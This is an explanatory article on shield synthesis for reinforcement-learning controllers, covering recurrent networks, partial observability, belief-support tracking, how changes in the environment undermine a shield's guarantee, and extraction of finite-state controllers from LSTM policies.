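# Shield synthesis for recurrent neural network controllers in changing environments

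## Shields, recurrent controllers and changing environments

A shield is a runtime component that stops a controller from taking actions it classifies as unsafe. Engineers compute it beforehand from a model of the environment and a safety specification, a formal statement of what must never happen. Most of these controllers are trained with reinforcement learning. An agent repeatedly picks an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward from the environment. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to earn more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

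That procedure does not guarantee safety. An agent must try actions to learn their effects, and some of those actions may cause harm. Penalties for accidents help, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may choose an unsafe action even when it makes the best choice it can with its current knowledge. A shield therefore restricts the agent's actions without changing the reward. During training and afterwards, it allows only the actions that the prior computation has cleared.

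Two things complicate the shield's guarantee. The controller may be a recurrent neural network (RNN), which carries a memory from step to step, so its actions depend on past inputs as well as the current one. The environment may also stop behaving like the model used to compute the shield.

### States, observations and specifications

The standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Because of this Markov property, a controller that receives the full state can act optimally without memory.

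In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the controller receives an observation o with probability O(o | s) instead of the state s itself. Several states may produce the same observation, in which case a single observation lacks the Markov property (Wang, He and Jin, 2026, *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*). The controller then needs the whole sequence of observations and actions so far, or a summary of it.

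Engineers often write safety specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states. Its operator G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use a hot-water tank as their running example. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither run dry nor overflow. A valve that has just opened or closed must also keep its setting for three seconds, to limit wear. Most of this fits on one line:

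G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

A fourth clause places the same requirement on opening that the third places on closing. This is a safety specification because every run that violates it does so within finitely many steps, after which no continuation can repair the violation. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, since no finite flight disproves it. Software can translate any LTL safety specification into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads a run step by step and enters an error state at the first violation. A run is safe if it never reaches that state.

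The environment model describes how states follow from actions. It can be much coarser than the real MDP as long as it is conservative, meaning that it allows every run that can really happen. For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues need only bounds on the flow: inflow of 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and outflow of 0 to 1. The shield doesn't need to know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which is unknown. The learner has to find the way to run the heater that uses the least energy.

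### From circuits to learning agents

Shields come from reactive synthesis, which automatically generates a correct system from a logical specification. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced them for hardware designs too complex to verify. Its motivating example is a traffic light where a farm road crosses a highway. The full controller might include car sensors, pedestrian buttons and elaborate timing, but only a few of its properties are critical. The two roads must never both have green, all lights must turn red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and an all-red phase must separate green on one road from green on the other. A shield for these properties took a fraction of a second to compute and used 5 latches and 41 logic gates. To test it, Bloem and colleagues gave an existing controller a bug that ordinary testing can easily miss. If the last car left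 the farm road at one rare moment, green jumped straight to the highway.

Their shield works for any controller because the synthesis procedure does not depend on the controller's internals. It also interferes as little as possible, changing an output only when a violation would otherwise become unavoidable. Shields for reinforcement learning kept both features.

The 2015 procedure needs only the properties as input. It allows for every possible future signal, so there is no environment model that could be wrong. That works when the property concerns the controller's own outputs, as it does with traffic lights. An agent's actions matter because of their physical consequences, and to reason about those, Alshiekh and colleagues had to add an abstraction of the environment as an input, which made the shield depend on a correct model.

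They tried the result on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. They report synthesis times of two seconds or less. The shielded agents kept to their specifications and, by the paper's account, performed at least as well as the unshielded ones and usually learned faster. None of the controllers was recurrent. The grid worlds used tables of learned values, the tank used two similarly simple learning methods, and the car and the game used deep Q-networks.

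*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* places shields within supervisory control theory, in which a high-level controller disables certain actions of a lower-level one. It also notes that Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related method that uses a theorem prover on continuous systems.

### Before the choice or after it

A pre-shield gives the controller a list of allowed actions, while a post-shield replaces any unsafe action the controller chooses. Alshiekh and colleagues called these preemptive and post-posed shielding.

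In software, a pre-shield is often a mask, a row of true-or-false values, one per action. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) wraps the training environment so that it supplies such a mask at every step. In one of its test worlds, where an agent can slip into lava, the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the specification throughout training, which shows that good scores are poor evidence of safety. The drawback of a pre-shield is that some learning algorithms don't accept a mask.

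A post-shield has no such requirement. It can be added to any trained controller, and the controller doesn't need any information about it. During training it can do some harm, because the reward may be for a different action from the one the agent chose. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that the shield executed. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. In their larger grid world, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the optimal path.

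### A shield for a drone, step by step

Könighofer and colleagues explain the computation with a drone that has to deliver a package without hitting a building. The map is a grid with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F, starting from the bottom left. A south-west wind can push the drone off course. If it flies north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p and lands diagonally in 5B with probability 1 − p. If it flies east from 4A, it reaches 5A or, if the wind pushes it, 5B. Both 5A and 5B are part of a building.

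To get an absolute guarantee, the designer ignores the probabilities and treats the model as a game. The agent picks a direction, and then a second player, "the environment", picks any outcome that the wind makes possible. A strategy that beats the worst possible opponent also works against every milder one, including the real wind, which is not trying to crash the drone.

The algorithm runs backwards from the unsafe states. Call that set D₀. Each round adds the states in which every available action leaves the environment at least one way into the set so far:

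Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ { s : every action a in s has a possible outcome s′ in Dᵢ }

The procedure stops when a round adds no states. Each state in the final set D is either already unsafe or dangerous. The states outside D form the winning region, from which the controller can avoid every unsafe state whatever the environment does.

This example assumes that the building fills cells 5A to 5D, that the map has no other obstacles, and that the drone flies only north or east, as in the game graph that Könighofer and colleagues draw. Flying north takes the drone either one cell up or one cell diagonally up and to the right. Flying east takes it either one cell to the right or to that same diagonal cell.

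In round one, D₀ consists of 5A, 5B, 5C and 5D. Both moves can end in 5B from 4A, in 5C from 4B, and in 5D from 4C, so 4A, 4B and 4C join the set. Cell 4D stays out because a flight north from there ends in 4E or 5E, which are both clear.

The second round adds cells from which the environment can force the drone into the enlarged set. Both moves from 3A can end in 4B, and both moves from 3B can end in 4C, so 3A and 3B join the set. Cell 3C does not join because moving north from it leads to 3D or 4D, both outside the set.

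Round three adds 2A, because either move from there can end in 3B. Round four adds nothing. The nearest candidate is 1A, where flying east might end in 2A, but flying north ends in 1B or 2B, neither of which is in the set. The algorithm has reached its fixed point, with six dangerous cells in a staircase to the left of the building.

What remains is to read off the shield. In each winning cell it allows exactly those actions whose outcomes all lie in the winning region:

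| Cell | North can lead to | East can lead to | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1B, 2B | 2A, 2B | north |
| 1B | 1C, 2C | 2B, 2C | north, east |
| 2B | 2C, 3C | 3B, 3C | north |
| 3C | 3D, 4D | 4C, 4D | north |
| 4D | 4E, 5E | 5D, 5E | north |

In the first row, the shield blocks a flight east from 1A, although the drone could not hit the building before its fourth move. Waiting until the building is close would be too late, because a drone that reaches 2A and meets the wind at every step goes to 3B, then 4C, then 5D, whichever directions it chooses.

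Running time grows in proportion to the size of the game graph, but the graph can be enormous. Designers shrink it by leaving out variables that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. Könighofer and colleagues say the method can currently handle billions of states. In one of their demonstrations, they model a second drone on the same map as actively trying to collide with the first. The shielded agent never violated safety and learned the delivery task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed.

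The same algorithm handles specifications with a time element once the designer has combined the automaton with the model. For the water tank, this gives a game with 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. An opened valve must stay open for three seconds, during which the inflow can be 2 litres per second and the outflow can be zero, so the level can rise from 93 to 99 litres.

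The game treats a very unlikely gust the same as a likely one, and in some environments no action is safe against every conceivable event. The usual solution is a shield that allows an action if the probability of an accident stays below a chosen threshold.

### Why controllers carry memory

The drone's shield and controller can both read the current cell, but in many tasks a single observation does not determine the state. In the video game Pong, an example from Hausknecht and Stone's *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015), a single frame shows the ball's position but not its direction of travel, which a player needs to place the paddle. According to *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026), a controller without memory is in general suboptimal in such tasks for this reason.

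An RNN supplies the memory through an update that it repeats at every step:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, usually the latest observation, and hₜ is the hidden state, a vector that stores what the network retains of its history. Another function maps hₜ to an action. The hidden state belongs to the controller and is distinct from the unobserved state of the environment. It is usually interpreted as approximating a belief, the probability of each environment state given all observations and actions so far. But training does not enforce this interpretation, which provides no bound on the approximation error.

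LSTMs and GRUs, the common kinds of RNN, use gates to control what the hidden state vector hₜ retains. A GRU updates this vector by hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ, where h̃ₜ is the candidate new content, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and the gate zₜ, with values between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old content the candidate replaces.

Hausknecht and Stone added an LSTM layer to a deep Q-network, the standard Atari game-playing network of the time, and fed it one frame per step. In a version of Pong that blanked the screen at random half the time, the network still played well, and individual LSTM units responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle. On nine ordinary games, it scored about the same on average as the original network, which receives the last four frames at once. They concluded that recurrence is a workable alternative to stacking frames but has no systematic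 advantage in learning a game. However, the recurrent network lost less of its score when observation quality dropped after training.

The choice between the two designs matters more for proving properties of the controller than these scores suggest. A network that takes four frames as input bases its action only on those frames, while an RNN's action may depend on much earlier inputs. Wang and colleagues found recall over hundreds of steps even in networks whose recurrent weights they left at their random initial values. They also construct a two-unit GRU in which two copies started from different hidden states never converge, even if they receive identical inputs forever. Predicting an RNN's action can therefore require its initial hidden state as well as its complete input history.

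### What recurrence and change do to the guarantee

Using a recurrent controller does not by itself invalidate a shield. The drone's shield checks a cell and a direction, regardless of whether the direction comes from a table, an LSTM or a random choice. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that a shield treats the controller as a black box. It depends on the controller's observable inputs and outputs, the environment abstraction and the specification, but not on the learning algorithm. With a post-shield, an RNN that takes its own last action as an input should receive the action that the shield executed. Otherwise, its hidden state reflects a history that never happened, which would reduce performance but not safety.

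Designers choose recurrent controllers because the state is hidden, and a state hidden from the controller is often hidden from the shield too. The Seaquest experiment avoids this problem because the shield read its inputs (depth, oxygen, divers on board) directly from the simulator's state, while the agent received only screen images. A shield on a real submarine could not do this. Suppose the drone's position sensor cannot distinguish 1A from 1B. A shield that relies on this sensor can at most allow the drone to fly north, the only move that is safe in both cells, and it must track which cells the drone could be in as the flight continues. It therefore needs memory, typically in the form of the belief support, the set of states the environment may be in given the history. The RNN's hidden state cannot replace the belief support, because it is an approximation without an error bound and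 a safety proof cannot rely on it. Könighofer and colleagues note that computing policies for POMDPs is hard or even undecidable, so designers settle for conservative shields that forbid some safe actions.

A change in the environment is a problem for every shield, whatever the controller, because the shield's guarantee is relative to a model of the environment. If the model lists a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the controller out of it. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the safety game counts a state as won for the controller if the specification still holds or if the environment has done something that the model excludes. They call the second outcome the "paradise state". It counts as a win because a shield only has to work in environments that conform to the model, and the computation needs some value for the rest. The theorem that follows rules out violations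 only until the environment departs from the model.

People in the field do not dispute this. In the July lecture *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, Könighofer (2026) calls an accurate world model the central assumption of the method. *RECREG* (2026), which develops shields for unknown environments, concludes that classical shields are reasonable only for known environments or simple specifications. That seems slightly too harsh on coarse models, since the water tank needs only bounds on two flows, although those bounds have to be true.

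A shield's guarantee covers the shield and the network together, not the network alone, which may go on choosing unsafe actions indefinitely. Alshiekh and colleagues state that a post-shield must stay in place after training. Even if the learner is penalised for each correction, nothing ensures that the unsafe choices disappear from its final policy, and if it instead receives the reward for the replacement action, training gives it no incentive to drop them. Bloem and colleagues regard the arrangement as a strength, since an inspector only has to certify the small shield and can ignore the complicated design. Certifying the network itself means proving that its outputs are acceptable for every input sequence in some range, which takes a lot of computation for an RNN because each step feeds the next. The effort may be worthwhile where no shield can run alongside the controller, but it does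 not avoid the modelling problem, because a proof that the network and environment together never produce a collision still includes a model of the environment.

Some environmental changes damage a shield more than others, and the mildest is a change in probabilities alone. In the water tank example, households might start to draw hot water at different hours. This changes how often outflow is high, but outflow stays between 0 and 1 litre per second. A shield from the worst-case game remains valid because it doesn't depend on these frequencies. A shield with a risk threshold may not, because it was computed from the old probabilities.

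Changes in physical parameters such as mass, friction or flow rate, however, can make an existing shield unsafe. If the tank is fitted with a pump that delivers 3 litres per second, the old shield still lets the valve open at 93 litres. Three seconds later, the tank may have overflowed, because the total inflow would bring it to 102 litres and it holds only 100.

Requirements can change while the physics stays the same. Suppose the operator now requires the valve to hold each setting for five seconds instead of three. The old shield would then enforce the wrong rule. If the controller opened the valve at a level of 93 and followed the new rule on its own, the level could reach 103.

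Finally, the model makes assumptions about the environment, such as that outflow never exceeds 1 litre per second. A leak of 4 litres per second violates this assumption. The original pump supplies at most 2 litres per second, so the tank runs dry whatever the valve does, and recomputing the winning region with the correct figures would show that it is empty. When no safe action exists, Könighofer and colleagues see lowering the safety requirement, if the application permits it, as the only practical option.

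## Shielding an agent that cannot see the full state

In *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020), Junges, Jansen and Seshia showed how to compute a shield that tracks the belief support, the set of states the environment may be in. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues combined such a shield with deep reinforcement learning and measured how it affects agents that receive only partial observations.

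### Tracking a set of states

After each action a and each new observation z, the shield replaces the belief support B with

B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0 }

The update collects every state that the action could lead to from any state in B, then deletes those that could not have produced the observation. It depends only on which probabilities are above zero.

Suppose a robot is in a corridor with cells 1, 2 and 3 in a row and a pit to the right of cell 3, which makes four states. Its sensor reads "wall" in cell 1, "clear" in cells 2 and 3, and "pit" in the pit. Going left always moves the robot one cell, except in cell 1, where it stays put. Going right also moves it one cell, but sometimes the wheels spin and it stays put.

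Suppose the robot is certainly in cell 2, so B = {2}, and it goes right. It ends in 2 or 3. The sensor reads "clear", which fits both, so B becomes {2, 3}. If the robot went right again, it could get from 2 to 2 or 3, and from 3 to 3 or the pit, so the shield blocks that move. Going left leads from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 2, and the next reading will show whether the robot is in 1 or 2.

A shield for a POMDP is a map from belief supports to sets of allowed actions. It allows an action in B if every support that may result, one for each possible observation, is winning, meaning that some policy avoids the bad states with certainty from there. For the corridor, the map has three entries that matter:

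| Belief support | Right can lead to | Left can lead to | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | {1}, {2} | {1} | left, right |
| {2} | {2, 3} | {1} | left, right |
| {2, 3} | {2, 3}, {pit} | {1}, {2} | left |

The sensor reads "clear" in both lower rows, but only one allows a move to the right. A shield without memory would have to treat them alike, so the robot would never get past cell 2.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses the same kind of shield inside a planning algorithm. It stores only the winning region and checks during operation whether an action's possible results lie in it, so shielding a large model does not require writing out such a table.

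### Why the probabilities can be left out

An agent that knew all the transition probabilities could track a full belief, which assigns a probability to each state, but this extra information would not help it avoid the pit with certainty. A robot with support {2, 3} is equally likely to be in either cell if its wheels spin on half of all attempts, and almost certainly in cell 3 if they spin once in a thousand attempts. Going right carries some risk in both cases, so it violates the specification, which allows no risk.

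Junges and colleagues state as a lemma that if one belief is winning, so is every belief with the same support. They also show that every subset of a winning support is winning. A tracker that keeps too many states in B therefore makes the shield stricter but not unsafe. If the tracker drops the true state from B, the guarantee no longer holds.

Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger reach the same result using games in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009). When the controller must avoid unsafe states with certainty, the problem becomes a safety game like the drone's, but played on sets of cells instead of single cells.

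The simplification fails when the requirement is weaker. Chatterjee and colleagues give a four-state example in which the controller has no choices. State 0 leads to state 1 or state 2. State 2 is safe forever. State 1 either persists or leads to state 3, which is unsafe. The controller cannot tell states 0, 1 and 2 apart. The real system has a positive chance of staying safe forever, since its first step may lead to state 2. But a calculation on supports tracks only the set {1, 2}, from which {3} is always a possible next step, so it gives eventual failure a probability of one. Each safe step makes state 2 more likely, which the set does not record. Shields with a risk threshold therefore cannot rely on belief supports alone.

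### What the model must contain

Carr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of specification. An avoid specification lists states that the agent must never enter. A reach-avoid specification also lists target states that the agent must eventually reach with probability one.

For an avoid specification, a conservative model is enough. It must include every transition that can happen, and extra ones only make the shield more cautious. For a reach-avoid specification, the model must include exactly the transitions that can happen. A transition that exists only in the model might be the only route to the target, and the shield would then let the agent enter a state from which it cannot reach the target. One sentence in the paper reverses the avoid condition by requiring every modelled transition to exist in reality, but the formal definition beside it is correct. Probabilities and rewards may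 be unknown in both cases.

The experiments use reach-avoid shields because an avoid shield can end up blocking every action. A reach-avoid shield still cannot make the agent move towards the target, so the theorem also requires the controller to be fair. A fair controller takes each allowed action infinitely often in any situation that recurs infinitely often. A policy that gives every allowed action some positive probability is fair. A trained network that always takes its highest-scoring action may not be, and it could cycle forever without reaching the target or violating the avoid part.

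From these conditions one can infer which environmental changes leave the guarantee intact:

| Change | Avoiding bad states | Reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Possible transitions become more or less likely | still guaranteed | still guaranteed |
| A modelled transition becomes impossible | still guaranteed | may fail |
| A transition missing from the model becomes possible | may fail | may fail |
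| The sensor gives a reading that the model rules out in that state | may fail | may fail |

In the corridor, worn tyres that spin nine times out of ten do not affect the shield's safety, but oil on the floor does if it lets the robot slide two cells to the right. From cell 1, the robot may then land in cell 3. The sensor reads "clear", and the update, which accounts only for one-cell moves, returns {2}. The shield therefore allows another move to the right, and the robot can fall into the pit. Every sensor reading before the fall is consistent with the model.

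A faulty sensor can cause the same failure. Suppose it sometimes reads "wall" in cell 2. The support then becomes {1} while the robot is in cell 2, so the shield allows two more moves to the right, which can end in the pit. Carr and colleagues consider partial models that may be wrong about probabilities and rewards but must be right about what the sensor can report in each state.

Sometimes the readings expose a wrong model. If the robot goes left from cell 1 and the sensor then reads "clear", no state fits and the update returns the empty set. This cannot happen in an environment that conforms to the model, so an implementation could treat an empty set as an alarm. This check would detect some departures from the model but miss others, including the slide on the oil.

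### The cost of tracking sets

A model with |S| states has 2^|S| − 1 non-empty subsets, each a candidate belief support. The corridor has four states, so it has 15 candidates. Only five can occur, because all states in a support must share the latest observation, but in general the number that can occur still grows exponentially with |S|.

No method can avoid that growth in every case. Deciding whether a controller can avoid the bad states with certainty takes polynomial time when the controller sees the full state. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the same problem is EXPTIME-complete in a POMDP, so it can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time. Quantifying the risk is harder still. According to *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015), no algorithm can decide in general whether a controller can reach a target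 with a given probability, or even approximate the best achievable probability.

The memory a controller needs can also grow exponentially. In a family of models that Chatterjee and colleagues construct, the system enters one of several loops whose lengths are prime numbers, and the controller cannot see which loop it is in or how far along. At the last position of each loop, one particular action is fatal. A reset action is safe only at a last position. To survive, the controller has to count steps until every loop would be at its last position simultaneously. With the first five primes, the model has 30 states, but the controller has to count to 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310, and it will eventually fail if it has fewer memory states than that.

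The models that people want to shield in practice are usually easier to handle. Junges and colleagues avoid building the full collection of belief supports and instead search for simple policies with a satisfiability solver, a program that finds values that make a logical formula true. The solver searches for a policy that depends only on the current observation and wins from some support not yet covered. Each policy it finds enlarges the winning region. In later rounds, reaching a support already in the region counts as success, so the solver can build longer plans out of short ones.

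In one example, three cells of a small maze produce the same observation. To reach the goal, the agent must go north in two of them and south in the third. No memoryless policy wins from the two northbound cells, because it would also have to go north in the third. Once the solver has found a winning policy for the cells further along, however, the agent can win by going north and then following that policy.

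This search never adds a losing support to the region, but it may miss winning ones. The shield may therefore block some safe actions, but it never allows unsafe ones as long as the model is right. Junges and colleagues report that the method handles models with billions of belief supports, while their more direct approach, which represents all the supports symbolically, generally fails to overcome the exponential growth.

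Carr and colleagues computed a shield for each of their six test domains within three minutes:

| Domain | States | Upper bound on belief supports | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 37 | about 10¹¹ | 2 s |
| Refuel | 270 | about 10⁸¹ | 6 s |
| Rocks | 331 | about 10¹⁰⁰ | 19 s |
| Evade | 4,232 | about 10¹²⁷⁴ | 142 s |
| Intercept | 4,705 | about 10¹⁴¹⁶ | 116 s |
| Avoid | 5,976 | about 10¹⁷⁹⁹ | 167 s |

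The bounds follow from the state counts and say little about the difficulty, since almost none of those sets can occur.

The method can time out on larger versions of the same domains. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) set a limit of 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. An Obstacle maze with only 401 states exceeded this limit, whereas an Evade model with 10,368 states took 25 minutes. This is probably because the Obstacle agent observes only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or on neither, so its belief supports are large and varied.

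They address this by dividing the map into regions, for example quadrants, and computing a separate shield for each. They build each shield from a small model that contains the region's own states plus every state reachable from them in one move. The model treats those border states as end points because another region's shield takes over there. During operation, the system splits the belief support among the regions and allows an action only if every regional shield allows it.

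| Model | States | Whole shield | Shield in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, size 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, size 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Evade, size 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Refuel, size 16 | 4,609 | over the limit | 860 s |
| Intercept, size 16 | 49,235 | over the limit | 4,601 s |

The state counts listed in the paper do not support its claim of a two-orders-of-magnitude improvement in the size of environment it can shield. Among models of known size, the largest it solved whole has 10,368 states and the largest it solved in parts has 49,235, about five times as many. One further Evade model was too big for its states to be counted within the limit, so the true factor may be higher.

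The theorem for the combined shield covers only avoidance. It does not rule out two regional shields allowing disjoint sets of actions when the support spans a border between regions, which would leave the agent with no allowed action. The regions are also chosen by hand, as quadrants for Obstacle and Refuel and as sixteen combinations of agent and opponent positions for Evade and Intercept. If the environment changes in only one region, that region's shield might be the only one that needs replacing, although Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu do not test this.

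### Training with the shield, without it, and after its removal

The six domains are grid worlds with sparse rewards. In Refuel, a rover with noisy position and battery readings has to cross the map without hitting an obstacle or running out of power. In Obstacle, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. In Evade and Avoid, the agent must not meet other robots. In Intercept, it must catch another robot before that robot escapes. In Rocks, it must choose between valuable and dangerous samples. Carr and colleagues trained agents with five methods: deep Q-networks (DQN), double DQN, PPO, REINFORCE and a discrete version of soft actor-critic (SAC). They used a pre-shield in the form of a mask.

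They give violation counts for REINFORCE, a basic method that updates the policy after complete episodes. Each count is an average over the six domains and refers to 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode:

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
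| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The theorem predicts the two zeros, given that Carr and colleagues computed the shields from the right models. The count of 1,023 is more informative, because it means that an agent trained without a shield still violated the specification in about a fifth of its episodes after training. Giving such an agent the belief support as an extra input did not make it safe. The support summarises what may have happened so far, but the agent must still learn what each action may lead to.

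In one Obstacle run, a DQN agent received the belief support but no shield. Its estimated value was 784 for going south and 733 for going west. South had the higher value because it was clearly better if the agent was in one column and led towards a trap only if the agent was in the next column. The agent went south twice and hit the trap.

Removing the shield was meant to free the agent from a component that may be too cautious, and to simplify formal analysis of the trained network, which would no longer have to include the shield. The removal began after 1,000 episodes, so all 1,867 violations in the sudden case must have occurred in the remaining 4,000 episodes. That is a rate of 47%, compared with 63% for agents that never had a shield. The agents had learned surprisingly little from the shielded episodes about what the shield was blocking.

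Gradual removal worked far better. Carr and colleagues applied the shield with a probability that they lowered over time, so the agent occasionally tried a forbidden action and received the penalty. The shield was partly responsible for keeping violations during training down to 27, so the 5 afterwards are better evidence of what the agent had learned, provided the shield was fully off by then. One violation in a thousand episodes is a good result for a learned policy, but it doesn't justify the abstract's description of such agents as remaining safe. The agents also still depended on the model, because they received the belief support as an input and, as Carr and colleagues acknowledge, cannot run without it.

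The shield usually helped learning as well. In Obstacle, a random policy crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded random policy reached the goal after about 47, so the shielded agent received the reward early in training. A shielded agent given only the observations also far outperformed an unshielded agent given the observations, the belief support and the list of actions the shield would allow. In Evade, the effect was small because the shield seldom had anything to block. A random policy reached the goal only 8% of the time with the shield and about 1% without it. In Refuel, the shield hurt performance when episodes were very short. Unshielded agents often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while shielded agents kept turning back to recharge and ran out of time.

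The shields that Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu built in parts also allowed no violations. During training, agents succeeded in 75% of runs with these shields, 90% with a whole shield and 25% with no shield. After training, they succeeded in 95% of runs with either kind of shield. The paper lists four domains instead of the earlier study's six, but its unshielded violation counts, 3,153 and 1,023, are identical. The counts were presumably carried over, so they should not count as a replication.

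### How much of this concerns recurrent agents

Very little of the measured evidence comes from recurrent networks. The appendix of Carr and colleagues lists no recurrent layer for REINFORCE, DQN, double DQN or PPO, so all the violation counts come from networks without memory. Of the five methods, only discrete SAC had a recurrent layer, an LSTM of size 40.

The appendix plots the LSTM agent's average reward in all six domains, with and without the shield, and with either plain observations or the belief support as input. Another plot, for Intercept, varies how many consecutive observations the agent received in training. There are no violation counts for the LSTM agent and no test of removing its shield. The appendix also lists settings for a deep recurrent Q-network with 15 LSTM units, the design of Hausknecht and Stone, but shows no separate result for it. The LSTM agent had less need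 of its own memory when it received the belief support, because the support already condenses the history.

The guarantee extends to RNNs. Junges and colleagues define the policies that a shield covers as functions of the whole observation history, and they explicitly aim to shield policies that are not based on belief supports. An RNN fits this definition because it computes its hidden state from that history. The experiments do not show how often an unshielded recurrent agent would violate these specifications, or whether it would keep to them after the shield was removed.

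These papers also do not study what an overridden action does to an RNN's memory, so what follows is inference. A post-shield can leave the network with a wrong record of which action was executed. A mask does not directly cause this problem, because the environment executes the action that the agent chose. Suppose the robot's support is {2, 3}, the network chooses right, the post-shield executes left, and the sensor reads "clear". The robot is now certainly in cell 2. But if the network has recorded its own choice, its history implies that the robot may be in cell 3. Even a network that does not take its last action as an input can make this mistake, because it computed the choice from its hidden state and may keep the choice there.

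The shield's own tracker must use the executed action. If the tracker in this example used "right" and the next reading was "wall", it would return the empty set and raise a false alarm. In other models it could drop the true state and allow a fatal move.

Masking has a subtler effect that would appear when the shield is removed. An RNN trained behind a mask never experiences what follows a blocked action. The first time it takes a forbidden action without the shield, it produces a history unlike any in its training, and its hidden state carries that history into later decisions. Wang and colleagues found that recurrent networks can recall information over hundreds of steps, so the effect may not fade quickly. Removing the shield gradually would expose the network to such histories while the shield still prevents most of the consequences, so gradual removal may be even more important for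 recurrent agents than for the agents in the table.

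## Turning a recurrent policy into a finite-state controller

Once the shield is removed, safety depends on the network alone, and an RNN is hard to check because its hidden state can take a practically unlimited number of values. One solution is to copy the network's behaviour into a finite-state controller, which has finitely many memory states, so that a program can combine it with the environment model and check every case. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, built a loop that extracts such a controller, checks it, and uses failed checks to improve the network. They extended this method in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021). Both papers start from recurrent policies, specifically LSTMs.

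### A controller with two memory states

A finite-state controller consists of memory states, or nodes, and two tables. For each node n and observation z, the first table gives the probability δ(a | n, z) of taking action a, and the second gives the probability η(n′ | n, z) of moving to node n′. Combining the controller with a POMDP produces a Markov chain, a model with fixed transition probabilities and no choices left to make. Each of its states is a pair of an environment state and a node:

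P(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · P(s′ | s, a)

Suppose a robot has to pass two junctions that look identical to its sensor. It must turn left at the first and right at the second, and a wrong turn at either junction leads into a pit. On 5% of left turns at the first junction, the wheels spin and the robot stays in place. The specification requires the robot to reach a dock beyond the second junction with probability at least 0.9.

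A controller with one node can only turn left with some fixed probability p each time. It succeeds with probability 0.95p(1 − p)/(1 − 0.05p), which is never more than about 0.24. A controller with two nodes can turn left in node A, move to node B, and turn right there:

| Junction and node | Action | What follows | Probability of reaching the dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, A | left | 95%: second junction, B; 5%: first junction, B | 0.95 |
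| Second, B | right | dock | 1 |
| First, B | right | pit | 0 |

The last column comes from solving one linear equation per row. In the first row, 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so the controller meets the specification. A belief-support shield would have blocked both turns at the start, because no plan avoids the pit with certainty.

Carr and colleagues give an example with five states, three of which look alike. A one-node controller that always goes up reaches the target with probability 1/3, but the specification requires 0.9. A two-node controller that alternates between up and down meets the specification.

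### The loop

Training starts with imitation rather than reinforcement learning. A model checker, a program that tests a model against a specification, first computes a policy for the underlying MDP, as if the agent could see the state. Simulating this policy produces sequences of observations and actions, from which the LSTM learns to predict the next action. Because the policy chooses actions using the full state, it never takes an action just to gain information. In RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover can test a rock before drilling, the training data contained no tests, so Carr and colleagues had to force the agent to test the nearest rock occasionally.

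Carr and colleagues next group the hidden states by inserting a small network that compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, which gives at most 3^B codes. They run the modified network in simulation, and every code that occurs becomes a memory node. They fill the memory table with the recorded transitions between codes, and the action table by querying the network's output layer for each node and observation.

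The model checker then computes the probability of satisfying the specification from every state of the combined chain. If the result is too low, the loop collects the critical pairs of state and node, those from which success is too unlikely. This set is the counterexample. The loop then measures how arbitrary the controller's choices are at those pairs, using the entropy of its action probabilities μ:

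H(μ) = −Σₐ μ(a) log μ(a)

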